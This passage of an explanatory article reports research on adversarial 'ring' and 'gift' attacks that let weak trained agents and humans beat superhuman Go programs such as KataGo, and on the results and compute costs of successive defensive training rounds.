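The attacker won far less often against two other programs that play above human level, taking 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even these few wins are surprising for a beginner-level player, particularly because it was predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's. People could adapt the method more easily. The expert beat Leela Zero when the program was set to 100,000 visits, and other players used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

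The online explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases its conclusion on the fact that strong human players can beat the best programs. That conclusion is reasonable if "superhuman" means that no person can win reliably. By the definition used here, KataGo is still much stronger overall than the people who beat it, because its results against the whole field are far better.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A trained exploiter found them in a million games, and people could then copy its strategy. The lack of an easy exploit in three days of OpenAI Five's arena therefore seems like weak evidence that none existed.

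### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new version with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

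Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tested two more defences. The table gives the results of attackers trained against each defended program. The last column compares all the computation behind the attacker, including earlier attackers it was built from, with the computation behind its target. (It gives 10% for the original attack because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's cost.)

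| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more attacks added | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
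| KataGo, May 2024, more attacks added | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones and then needed to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

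Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. It won 75% of its games with a larger, more oblong ring.

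The next defence resembled AlphaStar's practice against its exploiters. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved copy. KataGo played against attackers in 18% of its training games and against itself in the rest. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, which it had not met in training, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

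Two attackers trained without access to the intermediate versions won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096 visits. The repeated rounds therefore made a successful attack harder to find. They also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the original beat the defended version in 66% of games.

All nine attackers used rings, which differed in location, size and contents. A person would see these as the same trick, and anyone who knows how to stop one can stop the others. KataGo's network evidently learned to stop each more or less separately. The attackers' lack of variety may be part of the reason, since each continued from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters started again after every save.

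KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the ring weakness if the convolutional design was the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

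The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That is a lot of compute for an attack, since the transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train. The result shows that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An opponent that misjudges rings in the same way would not try to attack them, so neither side learns that they are dangerous. But they tested only programs trained by self-play, so they could not compare it with other methods. They suggest trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents. This may not fix the problem, since new exploiters easily beat the agents from the Street Fighter II league.

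The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that month, so their results don't show how exploitable later versions are. They also mention another group's 2024 program, which combined convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than an ordinary network but still made mistakes.

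### The cost of attack and defence

Every defence based on extra training worked well against the attacks it was built to stop. In the nine-round contest, KataGo needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days to learn to beat each new attacker, usually in more than 95% of games. The attackers needed between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days per round, and three of them still won few games once KataGo used 16 visits or more. In total, the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defences.

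A weak attacker could beat KataGo reliably while KataGo stayed frozen, but soon lost its advantage when KataGo trained against it. The attacker then had to learn a new version of its attack, which it could usually do given enough time and a frozen target to practise on. Tseng and colleagues suggest having the program update itself while attackers are still learning to exploit it, so that they have no fixed target, but they did not test this.
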